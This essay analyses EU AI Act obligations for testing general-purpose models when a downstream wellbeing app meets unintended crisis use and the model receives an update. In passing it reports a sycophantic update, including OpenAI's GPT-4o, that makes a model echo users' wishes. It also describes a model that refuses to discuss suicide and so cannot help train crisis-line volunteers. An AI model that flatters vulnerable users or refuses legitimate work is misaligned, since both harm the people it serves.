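Deciding whether a test is worth running is easiest when one party knows about the new use, can test for it and can fix any fault. With general-purpose models, these abilities are often split between different parties. The company closest to the users may notice a new use first but be unable to change the model, and the developer, who can change it, may not know about the use.

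### A wellbeing app built on another company's model

Suppose a company with 12 employees sells a wellbeing app for stress and sleep. Its chat feature uses a large developer's model through an API. The app comes out in January and soon has 10,000 subscribers. By June, about 300 of them a week are using the chat to talk about self-harm or a breakdown, a use that neither company intended or tested for. In September the developer updates the model, and the new version agrees more readily with what users say.

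| | Who knows | Who can test | Who can act | Who has duties under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: the app is released | The app company knows the purpose | The developer tests the model, the app company its product | Both | The developer must supply documents, and the app company must tell users they are talking to an AI |
| June: users seek help in a crisis | Users, and the app company if it looks | The app company, or the developer if someone tells it | The app company can change the app, the developer the model | Nobody clearly has to re-evaluate |
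| September: the model changes | The developer knows of the update, the app company of the crisis use | Both, but each lacks information the other has | The developer can reverse the update, and the app company can restrict the chat | The developer must update its documents |

In June the app company is best placed to notice the change, because the conversations happen in its product. The developer is less likely to notice it among messages from thousands of other customers. The app company can show users a crisis line, have a person take over some conversations, or rewrite the model's instructions.

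The law imposes few duties at this point. The app company hasn't given the app a new purpose, since it still sells it for stress and sleep, and its subscribers aren't deployers because they use the app privately. The developer's duty under the EU code to reassess the model covers only systemic risks, and 300 people using a single app would hardly qualify.

A good test requires knowing both that the model has changed and that people in crisis are using it through this app. By September, the developer knows only about the change, while the app company knows about these users but may not know about the change.

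*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes almost the same situation as a hypothetical. A start-up's mental health assistant begins to echo patients' wishes after a seemingly routine update, and the start-up withdraws it. The article, which presents research by the think tank The Future Society, describes this scenario as increasingly plausible after OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

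### What developers must tell integrators

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires developers to give integrators enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this information includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about the data used for training and testing. Developers must provide this documentation without waiting for a request.

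This list does not include test results. Article 53(1)(a) separately requires developers to document their evaluation results for the AI Office, but integrators have no general right to see that documentation. The app company could therefore learn that crisis counselling is not an intended task for the model without learning how often the model gives dangerous answers to people in a crisis.

The app company could ask the developer about self-harm tests. Under the EU code, whose text Zacherl reproduces, developers must answer integrators' requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. If the company asked on the day of the September update and the developer took the full 14 days, users would have about 600 more crisis conversations before the answer arrived, assuming each of the 300 users has one a week.

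The developer might also have grounds to refuse. It only has to share information that integrators need both to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the AI Act. A question about self-harm clearly meets the first condition. But if the app isn't high-risk, the developer could argue that the app company has few duties under the Act and doesn't need the answer to comply with them. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says developers can apparently protect trade secrets when they respond.

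Developers of free and open-source models don't have to give integrators these documents unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Update notices and fixed versions

In its guidelines on developers' obligations, the European Commission (2025) treats an updated model as the same model, however much its own developer has changed it. The developer must therefore revise its documents after the September update. Under the code, it must also keep earlier versions for ten years after it first releases the model. This would help an investigator find out later what the developer had disclosed and when.

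But the code's transparency chapter sets no minimum notice period for updates, so the app company could receive the new documents on the day the model changes, unless its contract requires earlier notice.

As a partial solution, many developers let customers use a fixed version of a model until the developer retires it. The app company could then test the September version before switching. Suppose it tests both versions on the same 400 made-up crisis conversations, and a clinician finds bad answers in 8 conversations with the old version and 24 with the new one. The company can stay with the old version, send its results to the developer and ask for a fix.

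Staying on the old version wouldn't have helped in June, because nobody had tested that version for crisis support either. If the developer repairs a dangerous weakness in the newest version, customers who stay on an earlier one also don't get the repair. When the developer retires the old version, the app company has to switch whether or not it has finished testing.

### What integrators and deployers must report

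The AI Act's main rule for passing information back up the supply chain is Article 26(5), which requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

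This rule would do little for the wellbeing app. Suppose an employer offers the app to its staff, which makes the employer a deployer. If the app isn't high-risk, the employer has no duty to report under Article 26(5). Even if it were high-risk, the duty to report a risk covers use that follows the instructions, and an unanticipated use often doesn't follow them. The employer might not be clearly obliged to report until a serious incident occurred. Its report would then go to the app company, and Article 26(5) doesn't require the app company to pass it on to the model's developer.

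Contracts can fill some of this gap. A developer can require integrators to describe their products, report serious problems and follow a usage policy. The policy might allow advice on stress and sleep but require a professional to review anything resembling therapy. The app would follow that policy in January but break it by June, even though the app company had changed nothing.

This could discourage the app company from telling the developer about the crisis conversations, because it may be admitting a breach of contract, and the developer could cut off its access to the model. Under a better contract, the app company would have to report the conversations, and the developer would agree not to end access while the two companies worked on a solution, except in an emergency. Ending access suddenly could also harm subscribers who had come to rely on the chat.

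A company with 12 employees probably can't negotiate such a contract. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes evidence that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, which can make that work less effective when those users have little practical control. The subscribers are not party to the contract between the two companies. If the contract makes the app company responsible for every new use, it settles which company pays but doesn't make the app company any more able to repair the model.

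### When retraining makes a company a provider

Suppose that in June the app company tries to solve the problem by training the model further on 20,000 examples of good crisis conversations. A company that modifies another developer's model can become the provider of the modified model and take on a developer's duties. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

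The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as training the original model. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model's risks in ways the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee.

The app company will fall far below that threshold. Computing power for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Because the company is retraining the same parameters, it can compare the amounts of data. If the original model was trained on 25 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the company would need more than 8.3 trillion to reach the threshold. Its 20,000 conversations, at 1,000 tokens each and used three times, amount to 60 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

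If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test. If one does, the new provider must document only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks, which would probably be too much for a company with 12 employees.

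An app company that retrains a model through the developer's programming interface may not count as the model's modifier. The developer still controls the model's parameters, and the Commission thinks this control may be an important factor.

Putting a model to a new use without retraining it requires no training compute, so it never meets the one-third test and can't set off a compute trigger in a developer's own framework. The same is true if the app company rewrites the model's instructions or connects it to a new tool.

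The test can also miss small modifications that matter. A modest amount of training can weaken a model's safeguards, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists duties that lawmakers could place on the original developer to prevent this. Lawmakers could require the developer to monitor how customers modify its model, block modifications above a certain size, and revoke access if a customer breaks the rules. They could also require it to state how far a customer can modify the model before it exceeds the safety margins the developer allowed for. These duties all concern modifications, so they wouldn't require the developer to look for changes in how people use an unmodified model.

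### Three ways to allocate the duty

The law leaves much of this case open, so the companies could reasonably disagree about who should re-evaluate the app. Lawmakers could assign the duty to whoever controls the model, whoever profits from the use, or whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

#### Whoever controls the model

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI product as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it does. Different companies can hold rights in different layers. Owning the finished product doesn't by itself make a company responsible for layers it can't control. The paper proposes a register of who holds each layer.

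Under this principle, the developer has to test the September update because only it could decide what the update changed. The app company is responsible for its instructions, its filters and the decision to keep the chat open. If it uses a fixed version, it also controls when the update reaches its subscribers and should test the new version before switching. If it had downloaded the model and run it on its own servers, it would bear nearly all the responsibility.

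The principle makes sure that whoever has the duty can act. But a developer can control a model without knowing how people use it, so it could do everything within its control in September and still fail to test the model for use by people in crisis. Wang and colleagues also describe a general reluctance to hold developers liable for what happens further down the chain when their general-purpose systems have many lawful uses.

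#### Whoever profits from the use

Under an old idea in accident law, whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs. The app company takes in €80,000 a month from 10,000 subscribers at €8 each, and pays the developer €6,000 to use the model. On these figures, the app company should pay for most of the testing.

The answer looks different if 2,000 similar apps use the model. The developer then receives €12 million a month from them, far more than any one app company earns, and could easily afford to test crisis conversations thoroughly.

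It is also hard to say who profits from the new use. Subscribers pay the same €8 whether they ask about sleep or self-harm, so the crisis conversations may only add to the app company's costs. If a charity offered the app for free, perhaps nobody except the developer would make money from it. Profit may be a fair basis for deciding who should pay for a test, but it is a poor basis for deciding who should run it, because the company that profits may not know about the use or be able to fix the model.

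#### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, which places liability on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. For the app's problem in June, that party is the app company, which can add a crisis line for perhaps €5,000, far less than it would cost to retrain the model. In September it is the developer, which can test an update once for all of its customers.

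The party that can prevent harm most cheaply isn't always the only one that should act. Suppose crisis conversations on the app cause €200,000 of expected harm a year. The crisis line would cost the app company €5,000 and prevent half of it. Retraining would cost the developer €30,000 and prevent half of the remaining €100,000. Both measures are worth their cost, but if the law made only one company liable, the other would have no financial reason to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a party that wouldn't bear any of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

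Splitting the bill equally wouldn't fully solve this. The app company would still add the crisis line, which would save it €50,000. But retraining the model would cost the developer €30,000 and save it only €25,000, so the developer wouldn't do it. A rule requiring each company to take the measures it reasonably could would avoid this problem, but the rule-maker would have to know which measures those were, and the figures are seldom as clear as they are here.

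This principle seems the best of the three for dividing the work, provided that lawmakers apply it to each task separately. The app company would have to watch for new uses, and the developer would have to test updates against the uses it knows about or could easily discover. Each would also have to tell the other what it found, because a company can share what it knows with far less effort than the other would need to discover it.

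#### What experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 international experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 AI risks, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). For nearly all risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks, while people affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3.

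This suggests that many experts would object if developers passed the whole burden to app companies and users. But the survey covered broad risks rather than who should test a new use of a particular product. The high ratings for both developers and public bodies also fit shared duties, so they don't help much in choosing between the principles.

### Proposals for shared duties

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues against giving one party all the duties, because that party would be liable for things it neither knew about nor controlled. Users know best what they use a system for but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the chain, and no single company controls the whole chain.

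*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing duties according to who can gather which information. The proposal is about fairness, but much of it would also work for the wellbeing app. The paper uses "deployer" broadly, to include companies like the app's maker.

Developers would study how their decisions during training affect the way their models treat different groups. A developer without the money for this research would have to disclose enough for outsiders to do it. Developers would also disclose which companies they supply. Deployers would disclose what people use their products for, which social groups the users belong to, and how the product stores and uses personal histories. They would also test their products before and after release, with real and artificial data.

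Raman and colleagues don't ask developers to remove all bias, partly because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's biases carry over into products. A fix can also damage good uses. A model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to help find old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from a home. A model that refused to discuss suicide would be useless for training crisis-line volunteers.

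If developers disclosed their customers, a regulator would know that 40 wellbeing apps used the same model. In September, it could ask all of them about crisis conversations as soon as one reported a problem. Raman and colleagues also point out that without such disclosure, developers and deployers can blame each other and delay a repair.

Customer lists are commercially sensitive, so developers might agree to show them only to a regulator. Users' privacy is a harder problem, because people in a crisis may not want an app company to record their ethnicity or sexuality. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that more disclosure could lead to more surveillance, and that heavy duties could favour large companies. They suggest limiting who can see sensitive data and asking less of companies with fewer resources.

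#### Duties that depend on the type of update

The article on the OECD's website deals with the problem the app company has in September. The study behind it examined 143 published change logs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk and only 4.8% focused on safety or security.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the study counted new features and wider availability, such as the release of DeepMind's Gemini app on iPhones, as possible sources of risk. The study also found that updated models did much better on standard tests than the versions first released, with accuracy on mathematical reasoning rising by an average of 32.3%. An app company that refused every update would miss such improvements.

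The article proposes a full risk assessment for updates that add capabilities or features or extend a model to new platforms. Minor improvements would need a simpler assessment or none. Developers would also publish standard documentation of every change and monitor its effects. An integrator that retrained a model or gave it new tools in a way that created risks would take on part of the responsibility for managing them.

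Standard documentation would clearly help the app company, but sorting updates by type could miss the fault that harms its users. A change that makes a model friendlier may look like a minor improvement, as the GPT-4o update might have, and the developer would then test it lightly or not at all. A safer rule would also depend on the model's known uses, so that a change in tone would require a proper test if many people were using the model for emotional support.

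### Responsibility inside the developer

Even if the app company reports the crisis conversations, the report may reach only the developer's customer support desk. The support agent might treat it as a technical complaint and not pass it on to the people who decide what to test before the next update.

The EU code requires developers of the most advanced models to allocate responsibility for systemic risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published in October, analyses this commitment and provides a checklist for putting it into practice. It covers four kinds of responsibility:

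- oversight of how the company manages risk
- ownership of particular risks
- support and monitoring
- assurance that the arrangements work.

In the wellbeing example, a monitoring team could gather messages like the app company's from across the business. The risk owner would decide whether to test the model on crisis conversations before the September update, and a board committee could question that decision. An internal auditor could later check whether integrators' messages had reached the risk owner.

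Under the code, people with these responsibilities must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk owner who can't get computing time for a test has little real authority. Developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibilities, so the AI Office can check who was responsible for a decision.

The commitment covers only systemic risks, so a developer could have an excellent procedure for cyberattacks and none for emotional support, even though it could easily use the same procedure for both. A clear risk owner might have helped OpenAI act on its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update, but only if that owner had the power to delay a launch.

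### What would settle the dispute

The Commission planned to publish guidelines on responsibilities along the AI supply chain in 2026, according to a list reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The guidelines could resolve some of the legal uncertainty and clarify what integrators must tell developers about new uses, but they could not add duties that the Act doesn't contain.

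Finding out who can best prevent harm requires evidence from real updates. A developer with 400 integrators could randomly choose half of them to receive 60 days' notice of an update, its relevant test results and a frozen version of the model for comparison. The other half would receive only what their contracts already required. After the update, independent experts would rate a sample of conversations from both groups' products without knowing which group each conversation came from.

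If products in the first group gave far fewer bad answers, this would support requiring developers to share information and leaving much of the testing to integrators. If the two groups did about equally badly, the researchers would need to find out why. Integrators might have lacked the money or skill to use the information, which would strengthen the case for making developers run the tests. Or they might have found the faults but been unable to work around them, in which case developers would also need a duty to repair the model or keep the old version available.

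The experiment would cover only faults that appear with an update. For new uses such as the one in June, researchers could examine a few hundred past incidents and record which company first knew about the use, when it told the other, and whether a change to the product or to the model solved the problem. Studies like these could not determine who should pay for the tests, because that depends partly on what people consider fair.
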